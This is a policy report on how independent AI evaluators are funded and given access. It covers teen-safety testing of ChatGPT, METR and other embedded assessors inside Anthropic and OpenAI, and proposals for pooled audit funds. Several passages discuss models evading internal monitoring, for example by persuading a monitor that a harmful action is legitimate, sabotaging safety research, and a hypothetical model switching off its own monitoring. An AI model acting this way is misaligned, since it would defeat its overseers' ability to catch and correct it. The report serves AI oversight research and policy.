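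ChatGPT generally refused to explain how to commit suicide, hide self-harm or starve. It got the worst rating largely because it missed too many chances to send a teenager to someone who could help. That is defensible, but a different reviewer might have given more credit for the refusals and rated it "high" instead.

The fiercest argument was about alerts to parents. Testers created more than a dozen new teenage accounts, linked each one to a parent's account and talked explicitly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour. No parent received an alert. The institute concluded that alerts seemed to depend on weeks of worrying conversations rather than on how serious any one conversation was.

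When OpenAI saw the draft, it replied that alerts start working only about three hours after a parent and teenager link their accounts. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reported OpenAI's complaint that most of the testing may have ended before then and that the findings were therefore "inaccurate". The institute checked and found that some accounts had been linked for more than three hours and others for less. It stood by its interpretation but did not say how many accounts were in each group.

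It should have, because the delay could also explain the pattern. The accounts that produced alerts had weeks of history, but they had also been linked for longer. If only two or three of the new accounts had been linked long enough, the institute has little evidence for its theory about account history.

Its evidence that alerts are rare is better. Before the launch, testers used one linked account for several weeks and sent 541 messages that psychiatrists had judged serious enough to warrant a crisis resource. The parent got two alerts, one three days late. After the launch, 251 such messages on another account also produced two alerts, both within an hour. OpenAI may not intend to send an alert for every message, but most parents would expect more than two. Parents also had no easy way to know about the three-hour delay, because OpenAI mentioned it on its help page only after the institute's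 review.

The institute's test of age detection was too short. Testers registered accounts as 19-year-olds, then said they were 13 and talked about middle school for seven days. OpenAI never moved them to the teen version, and the institute warned that such users "may never get" it. But OpenAI says it can take up to two weeks to estimate a user's age, according to Fried (2026), in *Not safe for kids*. The test therefore showed that a 13-year-old can spend a week outside the teen version, and could not show what happens after that. (OpenAI says it adds some weaker protections in the meantime.)

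OpenAI also told Fried that its own, larger dataset showed more hotline information reaching users under 18. Both sides could be right, because the institute's prompts are not a representative sample of what teenagers type. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's claim without its records.

If the institute made mistakes in its tests of alerts and age detection, those mistakes made a funder's product look worse, whereas funding bias would be expected to make it look better.

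### Rivals and ballot measures

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two AI developers that help fund the institute, compete with each other. OpenAI would benefit from a harsh rating of Claude, and Anthropic from a harsh rating of ChatGPT, so pressure from one might offset pressure from the other. But both companies would prefer standards that a chatbot can meet to a finding that teenagers should not use chatbots at all, and both could gain customers from a bad rating of Google. Google might come to think that it would be treated more fairly if it helped fund the institute too.

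Common Sense Media's political work creates a different conflict. It began working with OpenAI on AI guidelines and education in January 2024, according to THE Journal's *Common Sense Media to Collaborate with OpenAI on AI Guidelines and Education* (2024). Two years later, the two organizations were backing separate California ballot initiatives on children and AI. On 9 January 2026, Common Sense Media announced that they had merged the initiatives into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act and would pursue it through the legislature or a public vote.

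The measure would require chatbot companies to estimate users' ages, offer parental controls and alert parents to signs of self-harm. It would also ban advertising aimed at children and require independent safety audits, whose results would go to California's attorney general. Such a law could create work for the institute, or at least make its standards more influential. Nine months after endorsing mandatory alerts with OpenAI, Common Sense Media published the institute's finding that OpenAI's alerts were unreliable.

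Campaigning could bias the ratings in either direction. A group that needs OpenAI's support for a bill has a reason to rate ChatGPT leniently, while one that wants strict laws has a reason to publish alarming results.

Bruce Reed, Common Sense Media's head of AI, answered some of these concerns in an interview, *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* (Hendrix, 2026). He said that companies have no say in the tests or in what the institute publishes, that its funding is diverse, and that companies "yell" at Common Sense Media about their ratings all the time. He also promised that the institute would leave advocacy to its parent. *We Make Sure Kids' Pajamas Are Safe. Why Not Their AI?* (Reed, 2026) describes the institute's job as "evaluation, not regulation".

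The Health Effects Institute has a similar rule but, unlike the Youth AI Safety Institute, is not part of a campaign group. In the same interview, Reed spoke of the California laws that "we" had helped to pass. The Youth AI Safety Institute has also called on OpenAI to stop marketing ChatGPT for Teens and to keep teenagers off ChatGPT. This is a reasonable recommendation for a product it considers unsafe, but the public may struggle to distinguish it from the parent organisation's campaigning.

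Common Sense Media's record supports what Reed says about funding. Despite its partnership with OpenAI, the organization raised its risk rating for ChatGPT to high in October 2025 (Common Sense Media, 2025). The rating had still been moderate in August, according to MarketBeat.

### What would show bias, or its absence

The harsh rating of ChatGPT is only modest evidence of the institute's independence. Suppose an unbiased institute would give the worst rating to six in ten of its funders' products, and a biased one to three in ten. If bias and independence seemed equally likely at first, one such rating would raise the chance of independence from 50% to 67%, and a second would raise it to 80%.

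The rating of ChatGPT was also an easier test of the institute's independence than it looks. Common Sense Media had already called ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for mental-health support, so a milder verdict a year later would have attracted attention. The institute has not yet published an equally harsh rating of Claude, though Claude may not deserve one. The OpenAI Foundation was still on the list of funders in December 2026, but it may have promised its money before the rating came out. Better evidence will be whether the foundation renews its support and whether the institute becomes gentler as the renewal approaches.

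The institute could test for bias directly and cheaply by putting the same prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI in the same week, removing the chatbots' names and asking outside clinicians to score the replies. If its published ratings consistently favored its funders more than the blind scores did, that would be strong evidence of bias. Otherwise, critics would have much less to complain about. The institute would also need to report how often its reviewers agree with one another, which it did not calculate for ChatGPT for Teens.

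Blind scoring would not show whether the institute had delayed a rating or never begun it. To find out, outsiders would need to know which products it had considered testing and when, and how much each funder paid each year. They could check some of its findings by opening a new account and repeating a published prompt, at least until the developer changes the chatbot.

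## Outside assessors working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anyone can open a ChatGPT account and repeat the Youth AI Safety Institute's prompts, but outsiders cannot see how a model behaved during training or what it does when a developer's own engineers use it. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to show some of this to embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work within a developer. METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers could lose control of their most advanced AI systems, published two critical reviews of Anthropic's safety claims that autumn, the second based on work inside the company. METR takes no money from either company, but Anthropic decides how much of METR's evidence the public sees. In November Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

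### What the two companies agreed to

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work.

A Japanese news editor, 春夏冬 (2026), described the terms in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. Six METR employees received company computers, desks and access to internal tools roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks. It withholds customer data, legally privileged information and, usually, details of its models' architecture. Anthropic considers those details rarely relevant to risk, and a leak could be damaging because METR also works with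 rival developers. This caution is understandable, since METR disclosed two security incidents on its *Updates* page in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key to some publicly available models, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers; Transluce, a non-profit lab that investigates how models behave; and Goodfire, a company that analyses models' internal workings. The public terms leave several gaps.

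| | METR at Anthropic | METR at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risk levels, incidents, safeguards | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by reward) | Whether models try to undermine their developer's controls | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Monitoring and debugging of training |
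| Length | Unclear | Unclear | Four months | Six weeks | Unclear |
| Who pays the assessor | METR's donors | METR's donors | Unclear | Transluce | Unclear |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's risk team | Saved versions of the model and monitoring records from that run | Selected models, training data, monitoring records, staff | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts | Models' internal workings |
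| What the developer can redact | Set categories, which Anthropic interprets | Confidential information | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information |
| Delay | Unclear | OpenAI can ask for one | OpenAI can ask for one | OpenAI can ask for one | OpenAI can ask for one |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Independent of OpenAI | Two reports | One report, with no results on internal-only models | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
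| Who can end it early | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

OpenAI's assessors have much less access than METR has at Anthropic. Transluce warned in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the programme as much more restrictive than Altman had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) praised OpenAI's choice of assessors but reached the same conclusion. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

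OpenAI does not let Transluce publish results about models that the company uses only internally, which could hide important findings. Yet Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives internal use as one of the main reasons for having embedded assessors, because a dangerous model could do serious damage inside a company long before its release. Transluce will at least give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone above OpenAI's management will read them.

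The other restriction covers what employees tell Apollo Research. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can publish such information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a team switched off a monitoring system for a weekend. If Apollo has no other evidence, such as a log, and OpenAI will not confirm the story, Apollo cannot report the shutdown. It can only say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI cannot demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

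Neither company can threaten METR's budget, because METR relies on donations, has not accepted funding from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers. It does accept large amounts of free use of the developers' models. In August 2026 it reported that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, more than five times the Health Effects Institute's annual income.

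Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture differs because Anthropic pays for the work. 春夏冬 reports that Anthropic would prefer the money to come from a pooled fund or a government in the long run, but neither kind of funding exists yet. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate. Accenture is far too big to depend on one client, but the managers who run its Anthropic account might depend on Anthropic. The Goodfire arrangement raises a similar doubt about independence. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

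### A critical review that Anthropic could have blocked

On 20 October METR published a review of the section of Anthropic's August risk report on misalignment, which means AI models pursuing goals that their developers did not intend. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment was low as of 15 July. METR agreed, but thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. That is much less reassuring, because the models keep getting more capable. According to 春夏冬, METR also doubted that Anthropic's methods would reliably have detected a higher risk.

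Anthropic used a benchmark of how well its models could act covertly to judge whether they could evade its internal monitoring. METR objected that the benchmark missed some obvious tactics, such as persuading the monitor that a harmful action is legitimate. Models have since used such tactics in real incidents.

Readers could check this objection against the public version of Anthropic's report, but not METR's judgement of the monitoring, because METR had read a private version with examples of worrying behaviour and of how the monitoring had responded. These examples persuaded METR that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, and that models were more likely to sabotage safety research. METR recommended that Anthropic publish four of the redacted items. Without them, readers cannot judge how much weaker the monitoring was.

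METR had agreed to do this review before Anthropic announced the new terms, so the reviewers did not have employee-like access, and Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, though it did neither. METR said its discussions with Anthropic before publication led to small changes in wording and a better method for one of its experiments, but did not alter its conclusions.

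Anthropic also doesn't seem to have punished METR for earlier criticism. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access. Similarly, the car makers that funded the Health Effects Institute kept paying after unwelcome findings.

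But METR's October review was fairly easy for Anthropic to tolerate, because METR agreed that the risk was low. Anthropic would have much more to lose if METR found that one of Anthropic's models was too dangerous to use, which METR does not appear to have done yet.

### An assessment without most of its best evidence

METR next assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for safety because a developer that uses its models to help build better ones might improve them faster than anyone can test them.

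Access clearly helped METR here, because only someone with both the public and private versions of Anthropic's assessment could have noticed how they differed. In August Anthropic had said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less sure. Anthropic's central estimate was a factor just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated from private figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

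METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

METR's own estimate appeared on the same day, 5 November, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work behind it. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they held about fifteen interviews with its staff and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They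 guessed that AI caused most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

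Readers could see the results of METR's benchmark analysis, which used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests of AI models.

| Analysis | Recent progress compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main benchmark estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same data, other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
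| METR's overall judgement, using all the evidence | About 2 times, possibly nearer 1.3 or 3 |

These results alone are compatible with almost no speed-up or with nearly a tripling. Readers have to rely on evidence they cannot see to reach "about 2". METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. This makes the redactions a bigger problem, because another expert might have interpreted the evidence differently.

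Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible. A detailed account of how AI speeds up its research could help rivals speed up theirs, which would be bad for Anthropic's business and perhaps for safety. But the same details might also have been embarrassing, and outsiders cannot tell why Anthropic removed any particular piece of evidence. Anthropic could let a second vetted team read the redacted evidence and publish whether it agreed with METR, much as Harvard gave Krewski's team its confidential air-pollution data.

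The scope of Anthropic's redaction rights is also unclear. When it announced METR's access in October, Anthropic said it could require redactions only within predefined categories, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) noted that Anthropic decides what falls into those categories. Three weeks later, METR wrote that Anthropic had been able to redact "any non-public information" from the acceleration assessment. METR had begun that work in August, so older terms may have applied. If so, METR's next assessment should show whether the new terms let readers see more of the evidence.

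### What assessors can learn from inside

Supporters of embedding argue that the most important evidence about AI risk exists only inside developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that much of this evidence is legitimately confidential and takes expertise to interpret, so developers can't realistically publish all of it instead. Apollo Research adds that outsiders have usually tested a finished model shortly before its release, and could not see what it had done during training or whether the company's monitoring covered all its internal uses. Staff from METR, Apollo and Transluce helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*, so some of the proposal's supporters would benefit from it, but their factual point is hard to dispute.

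Assessors working inside Anthropic and OpenAI have found weaknesses that nobody could have found by sending prompts to a public chatbot. In March 2026 METR published the results of an exercise in which one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported that one of its employees and a colleague from another research group had spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI, with similar results.

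Embedded assessors can also work fast. METR published its acceleration assessment a week after it finished work at Anthropic, while the Health Effects Institute took more than three years to reanalyze two air-pollution studies. Speed is a big advantage because a finding about an AI model can be out of date within months.

Another argument for embedding is that it builds trust, which the nuclear industry also says of its private peer inspections. An engineer may tell a METR employee at the next desk about a problem they would never describe to a journalist. METR's staff can also ask follow-up questions when an answer seems incomplete. Meta's academic partners often couldn't do this when they needed to, because they didn't know what data the company had.

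### What the developer still controls

Critics reply that the assessors are inside only because the developers let them in. Kalkar and colleagues argue that independent evaluation now relies on the goodwill of a few valuable companies, which makes it easy for the industry to capture. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is not independent enough, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic published its terms, but those terms gave METR no power over the company's decisions.

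Voluntary access can still be a start. Anthropic has called on every frontier developer to accept embedded assessors and set 15 December 2026 as its target date for a proposal on how governments could support them. Lawmakers could learn from a voluntary trial what access assessors need, but a developer could also use the trial as an excuse to argue that a law is unnecessary.

Gyges' complaint about independence is mainly about friendships. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI companies' employees, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that under the rules for accountants, METR might have to withdraw. METR's defenders could answer that few people understand these models well, and that a ban on anyone with friends at a developer would exclude many of the best. The Health Effects Institute accepts scientists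 with past industry funding for a similar reason. But friendship is most likely to affect people's judgement when the evidence is ambiguous, as much of the November evidence was. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest. It could also keep people with close friends or partners at Anthropic off the team working there, and say so publicly.

Embedding may also narrow the range of risks that anyone examines. Kalkar and colleagues worry that assessments on developers' terms will serve developers' purposes rather than the public's. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors cover four kinds of risk, including addiction to AI and encouragement of self-harm, but OpenAI's first four assessments are all about alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. METR's team at Anthropic cannot see customer data, so it cannot study how Claude affects lonely users.

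There is a reasonable case for starting with loss of control. Outsiders can test a released chatbot for bad advice about suicide, as the Youth AI Safety Institute does, but they cannot test an unreleased model. The argument is weaker for harm that develops over months of conversations, because the records that would reveal it are also inside the company.

The last worry is that an assessor will soften its findings to keep its access. METR has enough money to survive a break with Anthropic, but it would have little left to assess there. Expelling METR after a harsh report would embarrass Anthropic, which gives METR some protection. But a developer could reduce access more quietly by answering questions more slowly, declining to renew a pilot or inviting a friendlier assessor next time. OpenAI must also approve the individual staff whom Transluce sends. Transluce's one good defence is that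 it will publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused, which would make a gradual loss of access much easier to see.

### Resident bank examiners

Anthropic compares its embedded assessors to bank examiners. Banking regulators keep staff inside the largest banks because a bank knows more about its own risks than any outsider, and someone other than the bank should notice when those risks threaten the public. The comparison fairly describes the assessors' access, but examiners in the United States also have legal powers that METR lacks.

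| | Resident bank examiner | METR's team at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Federal law | A contract that Anthropic chose to sign |
| What they can examine | All the bank's affairs | Most internal information, with exclusions |
| Questioning staff | Can question officers under oath | Voluntary conversations |
| Response to a danger | The regulator can order changes, fine the bank or remove executives | METR can recommend changes and publish |
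| Who pays | The regulator, largely from compulsory fees on banks | METR's donors |
| What the public sees | Usually nothing | METR's conclusions and whatever evidence Anthropic does not redact |

If METR found that a model had been switching off its own monitoring while Anthropic's engineers used it, METR could urge Anthropic to stop using the model and publish a redacted account. A regulator that found a comparable danger at a bank could order the bank to stop, and go to court if it refused. A bank employee who lied to the examiner could be prosecuted, whereas someone who misled METR would probably risk only their job.

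Federal law also makes many senior examiners wait a year before they can work for a bank they recently examined. Brundage and colleagues want similar waiting periods for people who move between AI auditors and the companies they audit, in either direction. OpenAI's protocols include "cool off periods", but it is unclear whether METR's staff could take a job at Anthropic the week after assessing it.

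Examiners with legal powers do not always use them. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 even though its supervisors had found serious weaknesses and could have forced it to act sooner. The public learned the details of their warnings only after the collapse, because examiners' reports are confidential. METR can warn the public in advance, but publicity is the only pressure it can apply. Redactions therefore weaken METR more than secrecy weakens a bank examiner, whose agency can act on evidence that nobody else sees.

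## Taking the choice of auditor away from the developer: pooled fees and licensed verifiers

Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own embedded assessors. A developer has even more influence over an assessor that it also pays. This arrangement is called issuer-pays, a term from credit ratings, where the issuer is the bank or company that sells a bond. Some researchers want developers to pay into a fund that would choose and pay AI auditors. Illinois, the only US state that requires audits of AI developers, lets each developer choose and pay its own auditor.

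### Shopping for a rating

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled home loans into securities and paid agencies to rate them. Many investors took AAA, the top grade, as proof that a security was safe. If one agency refused to give that grade, the bank could go to another that would, as Kalkar and colleagues recount, so a strict agency lost business.

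Shopping for ratings can inflate them even if every agency is honest. Suppose a security deserves less than AAA, but each of three agencies has a 20% chance of rating it AAA. A bank that must accept the first rating gets an undeserved AAA 20% of the time. If the bank can ask all three and use the highest rating, it gets one 49% of the time, assuming the agencies' mistakes are independent.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, reported that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated AAA in 2006 were later downgraded. This doesn't prove that the payments caused the inaccurate ratings, because the agencies also failed to anticipate a nationwide fall in house prices.

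Older evidence separates the two explanations better. In the early 1970s Moody's charged issuers for its ratings of company bonds, while Standard & Poor's still charged investors. In 2012 the accounting researchers John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's gave lower grades than Moody's until 1974, when it began to charge issuers too. Its grades then rose to match those of Moody's. The rise was in bonds with higher expected fees or weaker credit, where the agency had most to gain from giving generous grades.

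Congress nearly ended the practice for these securities. In 2010 the Senate voted to have a board assign an agency to each one, but the final law, the Dodd-Frank Act, told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, to study the idea first. The SEC published its study in 2012 and never set up the board. Under other reforms that did go ahead, the SEC examines the agencies every year, and a bank that hires one to rate such a security must offer the same data to other agencies so they can publish their own ratings without being paid. But issuers still choose and pay most raters.

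### An overseer for auditors

Accountants had a similar scandal a few years earlier. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) write in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud.

After Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002. This non-profit inspects the work of firms that audit public companies, and it can fine them or bar them from auditing public companies. The companies must pay a fee to fund it, roughly in proportion to their market value, so they cannot withhold money if they dislike its work. The SEC approves its budget.

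However, the fee pays for the inspectors and not for the audits. Each company still chooses its auditor and pays it directly. The 2002 law made this less dangerous by giving the decision to a committee of outside directors, and by stopping auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. Poor audits remain common. In 2023 the PCAOB's inspectors judged that auditors had gathered too little evidence in about 46% of the audits they reviewed. (They deliberately pick many of the riskier ones, so the share among all audits is probably lower.)

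A compulsory fee also leaves the PCAOB dependent on politicians. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish it and move its work to the SEC, though the Senate dropped the plan. Kalkar and colleagues still described the PCAOB as an independent non-profit in November 2026.

### An evaluator the developer cannot choose

Kalkar and colleagues would copy the PCAOB's compulsory fee but use it to pay for the evaluations themselves. Their evaluators would be independent verification organizations (IVOs), bodies licensed to check whether an AI system meets set criteria. An oversight body would decide which organizations qualify. A separately governed fund administrator would collect the fees and assign and pay an evaluator for each job. Neither developers nor evaluators could help govern the fund.

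Some companies in other industries already have to pay for reviews without choosing the reviewer. American drug companies have paid fees towards the government's review of their products since 1992. Britain's financial regulator can appoint an expert to examine a bank and charge the bank for the work.

Suppose the fund wanted to know whether a chatbot recognises suicidal thoughts that emerge slowly over a long conversation. Qualified evaluators would bid by submitting a plan that named the version of the chatbot, the methods and the evidence they needed. A committee would reject technically weak bids and compare the rest on quality and cost. The developer could object to the winner because of a documented conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but it could not propose a replacement.

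The evaluator might then ask for records of real conversations. If the developer refused, an arbitrator would decide whether it had to hand them over. If the records still didn't arrive, the evaluator could report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. Without this rule, a developer could pass the evaluation by withholding whatever might make it fail.

The fund would pay in stages, for example when the evaluator finished collecting data, delivered its evidence and submitted its report. The evaluator would earn the same whether the chatbot did well or badly. Kalkar and colleagues also rule out extra pay for finding more failures, because that would encourage evaluators to exaggerate. The administrator would not see the findings, so it could not easily reward evaluators for findings it liked.

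Part of the money would go into a protected reserve for repeating evaluations, investigating incidents and retesting products after a fix. Neither the developers nor the original evaluator could veto this work. If the developer disputed the result on suicidal thoughts, the reserve could pay a second team to check it.

A pollution experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that a system like this can work. Factories there chose and paid their own auditors, who regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In a study published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan gave some factories a randomly assigned auditor, paid a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians repeated some of the measurements. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit,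 and their factories went on to pollute less.

The experiment changed several things at once, including a bonus for accuracy in the second year, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from assignment alone. Measuring a chimney's smoke again is also easier than checking a judgement about a chatbot. The experiment still supports combining assigned evaluators with money for repeat checks.

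Kalkar and colleagues do not say how large the fees or the reserve should be. Two of the four also work for Humane Intelligence, which evaluates AI systems and might win some of the fund's contracts. Evaluators would still have a reason to please the administrator, who would assign the next job. That is better than having to please the developer, as long as developers do not gain influence over the administrator.

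### A voluntary fund and four levels of assurance

Koivula and Tlaie proposed a simpler version in July 2025. AI companies would each give 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI to a fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Koivula and Tlaie estimated that this would cost a leading company $10 million to $50 million a year, roughly what a large American company pays its financial auditor. Assessors would have to rotate after a set period, so that none came to depend on one developer.

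Capital spending is a poor basis for the fee. A developer that rents its computing power from a cloud company may build few data centres and so pay very little, even if its models are among the most capable. A fee based on revenue would be harder to avoid.

Koivula and Tlaie wanted the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, to start the fund, perhaps by expanding its AI Safety Fund. They wanted an independent non-profit to run it. But the Forum now runs the AI Safety Fund itself, so an outside administrator may not be a lasting safeguard.

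*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues, focuses more on how much an auditor can find out. It describes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). AAL-1, the lowest, matches the best current practice. Auditors at this level rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. At AAL-2 they see more private information, take less on trust and look at risks across the company. At AAL-4 they could rule out any serious deception by the developer. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and, soon, AAL-2 for the leading developers. They accept that nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4.

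These levels would make it harder for a developer to present a brief inspection as a thorough one. They would also show a limit of any fund, because an evaluator the developer had no part in choosing could still be limited to AAL-1 if it saw only what the developer wanted to show.

Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to expire automatically when the facts behind them change, so that a developer could not use a report on an old model to vouch for a new one. They would also create an "auditor of auditors" like the PCAOB. They are less definite about payment. They want standard contract terms that prevent developers from shopping for auditors, and say that other ways of paying auditors "should also be urgently explored".

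### Fifty million dollars from three developers

A voluntary fund is vulnerable to its largest member. For example, three developers might share the cost of a $50 million fund in proportion to their revenue.

| Developer | Annual revenue | Payment with all three | Payment if A leaves and the budget stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $30 billion | $30 million | Nothing |
| B | $15 billion | $15 million | $37.5 million |
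| C | $5 billion | $5 million | $12.5 million |

With all three in the scheme, each pays 0.1% of its revenue. If A leaves after a harsh report, the fund must either shrink to $20 million or charge B and C two and a half times as much. B then has a good reason to leave too, and if it did, C would have to pay the whole $50 million, or 1% of its revenue. The fund would more likely collapse or cut its work to keep its members.

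A might not need to leave. If everyone knows that A supplies 60% of the money, a hint that it might leave could be enough to make the administrator choose a milder evaluator. If A did leave, it could also refuse access to its models, which might matter more than the money.

The members could agree to pay several years in advance, but this would only delay the problem, as it did with the trust that funds Meta's Oversight Board. If the fee were compulsory, like Britain's gambling levy, A would owe $30 million whatever the evaluators found, unless it could get the law changed.

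### What three states have enacted

Illinois, California and Connecticut all passed laws on AI verification in 2026.

| | Illinois | California | Connecticut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs an audit | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | Nobody | Nobody |
| Who approves the verifier | Nobody in advance | A state agency | A state department |
| Who picks the verifier | The developer | Whoever wants the assessment | The company that opts in |
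| Who pays | The developer | The assessed company may pay | Presumably the company that opts in |

Illinois' *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) is the strictest law. It requires developers that make the most capable models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire a competent third party to audit them every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor can have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make the payment depend on the result.

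That last rule prevents only the crudest kind of pressure. An auditor that charges $2 million a year and hopes to keep a client for five years has $8 million in future fees at stake when it writes its first report. The developer can legally hire someone else the next year. The Act doesn't require rotation, and it doesn't specifically ban auditors from selling consulting services to a developer they are auditing.

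Developers will have good reasons to prefer a mild auditor. The law firm Cooley (2026) warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. Fines for breaking the Act, by contrast, cannot exceed $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

The law does better on access, because the auditor must get everything reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of the documents the developer publishes. The developer can, however, require the auditor to read these on site and restrict note-taking. METR has no such legal right at Anthropic. But the developer redacts the final report before publishing it and sends the state a redacted copy too. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the full version. Illinois officials may therefore have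 to judge a developer's safety without the evidence the auditor found most worrying.

The audit also checks only whether the developer has met the Act's requirements on safety frameworks and reporting, and the developer writes its own framework. The framework covers catastrophic risks, which the Act defines as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. A chatbot that worsened depression in thousands of teenagers, one at a time, would fall outside this definition.

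Illinois already has part of what a pooled fund would need. Large developers must each pay a share of what it costs the state to administer the Act. Legislators could have added the cost of the audits to that fee and let a state agency assign the auditors, but the fee covers only the state's own expenses.

California's law provides for licensing verifiers but doesn't require anyone to use them. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the text of the law, which requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set out by January 2028 how an auditor can qualify as an IVO. An IVO may take money from the company it assesses at "reasonable market rates", as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. It must stay free of the company's control and report any change in its funding that bears on its independence. The agency must also develop a procedure for suspending or removing an IVO, and consider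 conflicts of interest in doing so.

According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early draft would have required courts to presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved body had certified its model, unless the injured person proved otherwise. The final law says only that an audit is relevant to such a case and does not settle it. This was a sensible change. Issuers shopped for AAA ratings because investors relied on them, and developers would have had a similar reason to shop for a certificate that protected them from lawsuits.

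Connecticut's pilot leaves even more to the verifiers. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), each applicant must propose which harms it will check for, what level of risk is acceptable and how it will measure that risk. The state's consumer protection department can approve up to five organizations. The pilot covers harms including personal injury and loss of privacy, so it could address chatbots' effects on ordinary users, which the Illinois audits mostly won't.

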